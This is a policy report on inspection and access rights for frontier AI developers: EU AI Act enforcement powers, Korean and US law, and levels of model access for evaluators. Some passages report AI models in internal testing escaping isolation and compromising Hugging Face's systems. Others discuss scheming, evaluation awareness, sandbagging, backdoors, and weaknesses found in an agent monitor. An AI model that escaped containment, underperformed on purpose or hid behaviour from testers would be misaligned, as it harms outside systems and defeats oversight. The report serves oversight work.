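# On-site inspection and access rights for supervisors of frontier AI developers

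## What can be inspected at a frontier AI developer, and who would do it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten, with development costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The legal definition varies from law to law. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and an amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million.

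Outsiders know frontier AI developers mainly through what they publish and sell. On-site inspection would let outsiders examine a developer at its own premises or data centres, rather than remotely or through submitted papers. It is one of a wider set of access rights, which entitle an outsider to read documents, test models, check machines or question staff. Other industries have long experience of on-site inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among those where it is common. What to inspect is less obvious at an AI developer than in a meat plant, because the developer's main product is a very large file of numbers, and the evidence of how that file was made and what it does is spread across servers, message threads and people's memories.

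### From training run to release

A developer first trains the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer reshapes its behaviour with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error against a score. Both stages run on a compute cluster, often tens of thousands of linked chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model, so they are the asset a developer most needs to protect.

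The weights are only the end product of training. Training runs routinely fail partway, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and engineers restart them from a saved version, or checkpoint. A finished model therefore has earlier versions, along with code, data and training logs, which record such things as settings, data used, hardware use and errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists, among many other inspectable materials, the computing cluster's logs of who used how much computing power, and a reconciliation of the amount a company declared with the amount its systems logged. An inspector checking for an unreported training run would want roughly these records.

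Earlier versions of a model matter because behaviour can appear during training and then stop being visible. Charnock and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's o3 model, in which the rate of written reasoning that showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of reinforcement learning. They also warn that a model may stop displaying signs of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own while appearing to follow instructions) by the time of release. Someone who tests only the released version would see neither the rise nor its cause. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI has also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This record would be particularly useful to an inspector because the developer would have written it before knowing how the run turned out.

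The developer then begins internal deployment, using the model to write code, run experiments or help train other models, often before the public knows that it exists. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own testing and monitoring. Inspectors could examine transcripts of what AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) did, the permissions they had, the alerts that monitoring systems raised, and how staff responded. They could also examine evaluation records, including the prompts, scoring rules and raw outputs behind a published score, because a reader who sees only the score cannot tell how much it depended on them.

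After a model's release, inspectors can also examine the public version with its safeguards in place, user complaints and bug reports, and usually a system card (the developer's published account of a model's properties and risks). The decision to release leaves records too. Brundage and colleagues list approval emails, escalation threads and board minutes, along with staff interviews, attendance at meetings and casual conversation with employees. Casual conversation can help an audit because an engineer may remember why the team dropped a test or restarted a run when no file gives the reason.

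### Four meanings of inspection

People use the word "inspection" for activities that have little in common. The lightest is a request for documents. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, includes a similar requirement. As Charnock and colleagues note, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Documents are easy to request and are good evidence of what a company decided and promised, but they are poor evidence of what has been left out of them.

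Access to the model means being able to run it, which an outsider can do from anywhere. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also see and modify the weights and internal computations. Useful arrangements in between include two that Brundage and colleagues mention: access to versions of a model with minimal safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have answered a dangerous question, and permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further. In practice, outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and cannot run large or thorough evaluations in the time they have before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Companies have sometimes offered more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic,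 Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, access to their most capable internal models.

On-site inspectors can examine a developer's systems as they actually run. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer instead built a copy of its internal set-up for remote testers, they would struggle to verify that it matched the original, which changes constantly. They also argue that working on site is more secure, because remote testing often exposes credentials over the internet, whereas on site the company can supply the devices and lock the room. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work this way, in a lockable room at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to its systems.

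A continuing presence means that an inspector stays long enough to observe changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it, so the findings of even a thorough visit can soon be out of date. An inspector who is already there when something goes wrong also knows the systems and may have completed the legal paperwork.

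Access for one of these activities does not automatically include access for the others. In the summer of 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating a security incident, but Charnock and colleagues report that the groups could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Most outside testers, by contrast, can query a model but have no access to the developer's premises. A statute that granted only "inspection" could therefore provide site access without model access, or the reverse.

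### Three kinds of inspector

A supervisor is a public authority with standing powers to oversee particular companies, such as those bank examiners have. Early calls for one in AI were very general. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that regulators might need the power to request information, conduct site investigations and require audits. It did not specify whether investigators could inspect model weights or logs, or question staff, and it explicitly left open which agency should do the work.

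In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills develops the idea in more detail, starting from banking supervision. Legislation would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level without opening a formal investigation. They would have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. Wills acknowledges that officials may defer to an industry that knows more and pays far better, that their remit may expand, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they collect make them a target for hackers.

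An independent verifier is a private body, licensed or hired under a law, that assesses a developer and reports to it and to the government. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks) also calls for independent external evaluators. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to direct government audits partly for reasons of skill and pay, and partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Because an auditor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to go easy on it, they propose an overseer for the auditors, modelled on the American board that polices accounting firms, and urge work on other ways of paying auditors.

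They also grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much a reader may conclude from them. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. They consider the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. For now, even a diligent verifier with a broad mandate has to take some of what the developer provides on trust, and a public supervisor using the same methods would be in much the same position.

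A company can also admit an evaluator voluntarily, with whatever rights the contract provides. The most ambitious version is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer on a continuing basis with access like an employee's. OpenAI named four organisations for a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the terms as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no ownership by the developers, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings. A legislature could write such conditions into law, but under a voluntary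 scheme the evaluator has to negotiate for them.

### Whether published reports are enough

The usual justification for inspection, which is expensive and intrusive, is that developers decide what goes into their published reports. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The people judging whether a model is safe enough also work for a company in a hurry to release it. Fuller publication would help only up to a point, because some of the secrecy is legitimate. A detailed account of how a safeguard works, for example, would also help people break it. These are the reasons for letting a few outsiders see confidential material and report their conclusions.

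The timing of inspections matters because models can cause harm during internal deployment, before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their isolated environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a final version, shortly before release, could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research was on its way to becoming an embedded evaluator and so had a stake in the conclusion, but that does not change the order of events.

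The opposing view is that transparency duties backed by liability are enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, sets out the reasoning for transparency, which is that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the means to check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One attraction of this approach is that officials learn what is worth asking before they gain rights of access.

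Liability gives a developer a financial reason to inspect itself, and the developer knows better than any official where to look. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and let California's attorney general seek damages where a breach led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only above some amount of training compute, companies may arrange their work to stay just below it, and regulators may respond by auditing training practices, at considerable cost to both sides and with no matching gain in safety. They are criticizing the compute threshold, and would instead regulate the company as a whole, though they leave open how demanding the rules should be.

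Neither disclosure nor liability is sure to catch a problem before it does harm. A developer can disclose only what it has noticed, and according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported security incidents in its own testing that at first went undetected. Liability applies only after the harm, and Wills doubts that it handles society-wide risks well, such as help with building weapons. Some supporters of disclosure accept part of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going beyond the Californian and New York laws, with regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator who publishes a review of them. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much access outsiders should have beyond the developer's documents, and whether the developer may refuse it.

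There is still little direct evidence that inspection prevents harm. The best comes from March 2026, when one METR employee, at Anthropic's invitation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

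## Powers to order access and to enter premises

METR's employee spent those three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic had asked for the test. A supervisor also needs a way to get access when a developer is unwilling. A law can require the developer to provide access and fine it for refusing, or it can authorise officials to enter the premises and inspect them. For general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act relies on fines. The Act has also included a power of entry since 2026, but only for products built on the models.

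### From an informal request to a fine

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. In the intervening year, the office could only talk with developers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough. A developer that answers vaguely at this stage loses goodwill, but the Commission cannot fine it for that.

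As a first formal step under Article 91 (in the Commission's consolidated text of the Act), the Commission may request the documentation that developers must already keep, plus any further information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the whole system, since the AI Office cannot judge a developer without reliable information about what its models can do and how it trained them. A weakness of these requests is that the developer compiles the answer itself.

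Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office may do this to check compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so it will normally have asked for documents first. It does not have to request documents first if it is investigating systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. Such an investigation is expected to follow a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, though the office may act without one. The Commission may then request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) or other technical means, including source code.

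The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure for requesting access. Under Article 2(1), a request takes the form of a decision. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit, and it may set minimum speeds and capacities. The company therefore knows what it has to supply, and the Commission can later show exactly what the company withheld. Article 2(4) obliges the company to provide access, without undue delay and within the time limit, to every element of the model that the evaluation needs, which can include the model weights.

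Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation fixes a standard deadline. A company can request an extension before the deadline if it gives reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. Delay could often harm an investigation of a frontier model, because developers keep changing these models.

If the deadline passes, Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to open proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission can demand documents or access without opening proceedings. It must send the company its preliminary findings and, under Article 7, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can also see the Commission's file, subject to protections for confidential material. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds the general procedural rights that EU product law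 gives businesses, including a statement of reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to be heard.

After that, the Commission may fine the company under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to make a model available for evaluation without proving that the model is dangerous or that the developer broke any other rule. It must show intent or negligence, which should be easy when the company has refused to comply with a written decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years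 plus any time the case spends in court.

EU regulators can often impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in its list of what the Commission must weigh when fixing an amount, and the implementing regulation does so in its rules on time limits, but neither text grants a power to impose them on model providers or sets a rate. Without a daily penalty, a company that has already decided to pay the fine rather than comply has little financial reason to change its mind later.

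### Interim measures and orders to withdraw a model

A case of this kind can take months, and the model may stay on sale throughout. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can therefore order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. To do so, the Commission needs prima facie evidence of an infringement of the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

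A refusal of access probably meets the infringement requirement, since Article 92 obliges providers to comply. But it does not by itself show urgency, and the Commission may want access in order to find out whether the risk is serious. It would have to show urgency with other evidence, such as a security incident, published test results or the scientists' warning.

A developer could also challenge the legal basis of an interim order. An implementing regulation can specify details of the Act but cannot add to it, and none of the Act's articles on information, evaluation, measures or fines for model providers mentions interim measures. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that an interim order only lets it do so sooner. That answer is reasonable, but it is open to enough dispute that a well-funded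 company could take the matter to court.

A company that refuses access can block one of the Commission's powers under Article 93. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to serious and substantiated concern, and a refusal prevents that evaluation. The Commission would then have to fall back on its more drastic power to restrict or withdraw the model, which does not require a completed evaluation. That prospect may discourage refusals, provided that companies believe the Commission would actually take a popular AI model off the European market.

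### Whether the Commission may enter a developer's premises

The EU AI Act does not give the European Commission a right to enter premises when it supervises a general-purpose AI model as such. Article 91 covers documents and information, Article 92 covers access by technical means, and Article 93 covers corrective measures.

The implementing regulation mentions "internal access" and access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but these words are a weak basis for a power to visit a data centre. The company provides this access, and the regulation has no rules on entering buildings, sealing rooms or calling the police. As with interim measures, a procedural regulation cannot create a coercive power that the Act lacks. A company might well choose to invite evaluators to work on site because that is the safest way to comply.

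Several EU laws let regulators inspect companies on site. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms and search engines, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the very largest services, and authorised officials may enter any premises, land and means of transport of the provider (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). The Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms, has a similar article, also reproduced by Prighter, under which officials may examine and copy business records in any medium. For ordinary products, Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), provides for unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks. The AI Act's rules on models contain no such article, and given these precedents the omission is unlikely to be accidental.

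In 2026 the EU added a power of entry to the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, inserts a new Article 75a, under which the AI Office may carry out remote or on-site inspections. Its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They must inform the national authority beforehand, but the article does not require them to warn the company. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help and may call in the police. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026, when enforcement against model providers also began.

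The new power covers AI systems, which EU law distinguishes from models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and tools. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, with exceptions for some regulated products and public uses. It also supervises systems built into very large platforms and search engines. Most frontier developers sell a chatbot based on their own model, so most are subject to inspection.

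The purpose of the visit must still be to inspect the system. Officials could enter to check whether a chatbot engages in a practice that the Act prohibits, or whether it follows the rules on marking AI-generated content. They could not use the chatbot as a pretext for investigating how the developer assessed its model for biological-weapons risk. In practice the two would be hard to separate, because records about a chatbot's behaviour often cover the model too. Under the EUR-Lex text, the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. A lawful inspection of a system might therefore produce evidence for a case about a model, though the developer would surely object if the Commission seemed to have planned this.

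Where national law requires a judge's approval for the inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the office suspects an infringement and how serious it is. The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's case file, and only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful. The right of entry covers only premises "located in the Union". A developer's European office may hold sales staff, lawyers and some researchers while the model runs on another continent. Officials may examine data regardless of the medium that holds it, but the article does not settle whether they could insist on using an employee's laptop in Dublin to read files from a server in the United States.

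### Entry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, goes further than the EU on entry but has much weaker penalties. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT may demand materials when the ministry finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a complaint about one. The minister may also send officials into a company's offices or workplaces to examine its books, documents and other materials. The duties include labelling AI-generated output and managing the risks of models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. The Korean power of entry therefore directly covers the safety of the largest models, unlike the EU's.

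The largest administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer. It applies to a company that ignores an order to stop or correct a breach, and the Act lists no separate fine for refusing to admit inspectors. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, lasting until at least January 2027, in which it will impose no fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights.

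### When an American inspector needs a warrant

In the United States, a statute that authorises inspections may not be enough to make them lawful. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable government searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to business premises as well as homes. Voluntary visits like METR's do not raise this problem because the developer consents to them.

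The leading case on refusal is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector into its working area without a warrant. The statute allowed inspections without one, but the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional. It also made the warrant fairly easy to get. An inspector need only show that the business was selected under a reasonable and neutral plan, not that the owner has probably broken the law. A plan to inspect each of the country's five to ten frontier developers once a year would be about as neutral as possible.

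Demands for records follow a related rule. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand, and owners who refused could be jailed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the requirement because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. A law that let officials demand training logs on the spot, with an immediate penalty for refusing, would have the same defect. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the developer challenge the demand before any penalty applies.

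Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement, because their owners can expect government inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen vehicles and parts, and it set three conditions for similar searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion and the time, place and scope of their visits. In *Patel* the majority counted only four industries that the Court had placed in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, despite their long history of licensing and sanitary rules. Justice Scalia, dissenting, replied that lower courts had recognised many more, including pharmacies,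 nursing homes and rabbit dealers.

Frontier AI would probably fail this test today. The government could easily show its interest, especially after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The *Patel* majority also stressed that hotels, unlike the four industries, pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. But existing American laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors. Hotels are regulated more heavily than that, and none of these laws sets up the regular, limited inspections that *Burger* requires.

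The newness of the industry is not a decisive objection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court observed that if age were decisive, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. A licensing law of the kind Wills proposes, with scheduled inspections and a defined scope, might therefore bring frontier AI within the exception. It would still be difficult to show that warrantless inspection is necessary. Inspectors may need to arrive unannounced because engineers can delete logs quickly, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, so the need for surprise alone does not justify doing without one. Since inspectors can obtain a warrant with little effort, a legislature would be wiser to require one than to make the whole scheme depend on the exception.

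The Fourth Amendment may still apply if the inspectors are private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. An inspection by an auditor whom the developer chooses and admits, as under Illinois's SB 315, is easier to defend than one by an auditor whom the state sends in. None of these cases involved an order to let officials test a company's model from outside, which resembles a demand for records in some ways and a search in others.

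### A refusal, step by step

In this example, an American company has worldwide turnover of €40 billion, an office in Dublin and a chatbot that many Europeans use. Its newest model runs on servers in Texas. The AI Office suspects a systemic risk and wants to test the model, but the company refuses access throughout. The dates below are invented, but the intervals from March onwards follow the EU rules.

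| Step | What happens | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | In January 2027 the AI Office asks about internal safety tests, and the company declines to discuss them. | Nothing |
| Request for documents, Article 91 | In February the company sends an incomplete set. | A fine of up to €1.2 billion |
| Decision ordering access, Article 92 | The decision arrives on 1 March and allows 14 days. The company lets the deadline of 15 March pass. | A fine of up to €1.2 billion |
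| Preliminary findings | They arrive on 1 April. The company has until at least 22 April to reply. | The Commission may decide without its reply |
| Fine, Article 101 | The Commission can impose it from 23 April at the earliest. | €1.2 billion at most, subject to court review |
| Market measures, Article 93 | The Commission asks the company to withdraw the model from the EU. | Lost sales, and a possible fine for ignoring the request |
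| Interim measures | The Commission can order these before it opens proceedings, if it can show urgency. | Lost sales while the order lasts |
| Entry | The Commission has no power to enter premises to evaluate the model. | Nothing |

The maximum fine is 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion, far above the alternative ceiling of €15 million. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the refusal, so the actual fine could be much lower. It is unclear whether refusing to comply with a second decision would expose the company to another fine of the same size.

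Losing the European market could cost the company more than a fine. If a fifth of its turnover came from the EU and depended on this model, withdrawal would cost it €8 billion a year in sales, more than six times the maximum fine. Withdrawal would also deprive European businesses of a tool they may rely on, so the company has reason to doubt that the Commission would go through with it.

If the dispute concerned the chatbot instead, the company could face periodic penalties for refusing an inspection. The Digital Omnibus caps these at 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €5.5 million a day for this company. At that maximum, the penalties would take 219 days to reach €1.2 billion. Officials could also enter the Dublin office, with a judge's authorisation if Irish law required it, and order the company to preserve relevant data. They might find emails, test reports and people who know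 the model well, but they would be less likely to find the model itself.

The Commission has no power of its own in Texas, so its officials cannot enter the data centre, and no American judge can give them a warrant under the AI Act. The Commission could collect its fine from the company's assets in Europe, but American courts traditionally decline to enforce foreign penalties. A federal statute allows American judges to order people to produce documents or testimony for use in foreign proceedings, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the statute could apply to a Commission competition case. But judges may refuse such requests, and an order to let foreign officials test a model would go well beyond the documents at issue in that case. The company could pay the €1.2 billion fine, stop selling the model in Europe and keep the weights where they are, without the Commission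 having run any tests.

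## Access to models and their weights

Even if the company in this example had obeyed the Commission's decision, the value of the tests would have depended on how much of the model the testers could reach. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Grey-box access falls between the other two and offers a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Each level includes several rights that a developer can grant or refuse separately, and an inspector learns something different from each right.

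### What each level adds

An inspector who uses the public interface sees what customers see, which is enough to measure how the finished product behaves. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, asked roughly 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The best models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Refusals and poor answers are harder to interpret, because they may come from the safeguards or from a lack of ability. An inspector who has only the public interface also cannot test a model before it goes on sale.

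Testing a model without its safeguards lets supervisors determine whether it answers poorly because it lacks the ability or because the safeguards intervene. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also screen questions and answers with separate programs called classifiers. For testing, they can switch off the classifiers and supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. Suppose the public version gives useful answers to 3 of 100 questions about chemical weapons. That result alone does not show how much the safeguards are blocking. If the helpful-only version gives useful answers to 80, the safeguards are blocking nearly all the useful answers, and anyone who gets round them gains a capable assistant. If it gives useful answers to only 4, getting round the safeguards would achieve little.

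Even a helpful-only model can perform worse on a test than it is able to, which researchers call "sandbagging". Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. An inspector who can read the raw text may find that the model worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one, or wrote that it was probably being tested. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence that the model was not sandbagging, because a model can reach an answer without writing down the steps, and the steps it writes do not always match the computation that produced the answer.

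Rare behaviour is difficult to find by asking a model questions. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an inspector who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An inspector with grey-box access to the word probabilities can instead calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. A three-word answer whose words have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 has a probability of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This calculation covers only one exact wording, so the inspector still has to think of the wordings that matter.

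Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. To look for dishonesty, a researcher can record activations while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then train a simple detector, called a probe, to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The researcher runs the probe while the model answers test questions. The probe may flag possible dishonesty even when the answer and written reasoning both look innocent. But it may have learned an irrelevant difference between the true and false statements, so the researcher needs to confirm its results in another way.

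An inspector who can change a model's activations, as well as read them, can push the model towards a behaviour without searching for a prompt that triggers it. This is particularly useful against backdoors, which are behaviours someone trains into a model to appear only after a specific trigger. A black-box tester would have to guess the trigger. Charnock and colleagues consider backdoors very hard to detect from outside, even for a tester who has the full training dataset.

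Access to a model's weights is useful because it frees inspectors from relying on the tools the developer has built into an interface. Inspectors can learn little by reading the weights, which are unlabeled numbers, but they can use them to compute gradients, which show how the output would change if any one number inside the model changed slightly. Gradients can guide a search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. With the weights of two versions, inspectors can also see whether a supposedly minor update altered most of the model or only a small part of it.

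An inspector with the right to modify and retrain a model can test what other people could make it do by modifying it. The inspector fine-tunes the model on a set of examples and repeats the earlier tests. If a capability the model seemed to lack appears after a handful of examples, the model probably already had it, but if it appears only after long training on detailed technical material, the training may have added it. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which Che and colleagues (2025) needed no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo the effects of leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. This kind of test is close to ordinary use for a model that has public weights or that customers can fine-tune through an interface.

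The levels of access are not strictly ordered. A developer can fine-tune a model on an inspector's training examples and let the inspector query the result without disclosing any weights or activations. Charnock and colleagues therefore classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. They classify fine-tuning as white-box access only if the inspector can also choose the loss function, the formula that defines error during training.

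### Inspecting weights in place or receiving a copy

"Access to weights" can mean that the weights stay on the developer's servers and inspectors examine them through an interface or at a terminal on the developer's premises. It can also mean that inspectors receive a copy, which they store and run on their own machines.

A copy of the weights gives inspectors more independence. They can repeat a test years later, after the developer has withdrawn the model, and the developer cannot slow the work down or watch it. But inspectors need a compute cluster large enough to run a frontier model, engineers who can operate it, and security good enough to protect the weights.

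BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued to the Commission that inspectors do not need the weights. It proposed controlled interfaces with audit trails, joint testing or secure environments, all of which leave the weights in the developer's custody. It noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models accepts interface access, testing on the developer's premises or secure hardware. BSA treats these as alternatives to weight access, but some of them could provide it. For example, an interface can let an inspector read activations, compute gradients and start a fine-tuning run while the weights stay with the developer.

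For most tests, examining a model in place should produce the same findings as examining a copy, because the same computation gives the same result wherever it runs. The main weakness is that the inspector has to trust the developer to load the right model. Inspectors can reduce this problem with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. If the weights being tested and the weights serving customers have the same hash, they are the same file. The inspector must be able to watch both hashes being computed, which is one reason to do the work on site.

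Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, could in principle replace some of that trust. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must first become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. A regulator that wants deep access in the next year or two will probably have to rely on ordinary interfaces and supervised rooms.

### Evidence that shallow access weakens findings

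Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only ask a model questions cannot reliably find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) or backdoors. They also argued that developers could offer many white-box tools through an interface without handing over the weights. Casper is also a co-author of the 2026 paper on external access.

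The problem appeared in practice in April 2025, when METR tested OpenAI's o3 model. METR acknowledged that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information important for interpreting the results. Uuk (2026) quotes both statements in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. Because METR could not rule out such underperformance, a low score in that test was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, though none of this suggests that o3 did underperform on purpose.

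Some evaluators have since been able to read models' reasoning and have had more time, but Charnock and colleagues still describe access as inconsistent. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance helps an evaluator judge its own results but includes no evidence that the evaluator can check.

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo warned that the model's deception rate might have been low partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. More questions of the same kind would not have shown whether this was so, since the model could have recognised those too. Full transcripts of Anthropic's internal tests, or a probe that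 detects such recognition in the model's activations, would have been more likely to show it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of 2026 covered the most capable internal models at four companies. But an evaluator can have access to the newest model and still see only its outputs. More time can partly make up for this, because an evaluator without access to word probabilities can take more samples to make estimates more precise. Even with more time, though, a well-hidden backdoor is hard to find by asking questions.

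Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the stakes. Black-box access and minimal information might suffice for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the release decision depends on the result. They relate these levels to the code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but leaves the word largely undefined.

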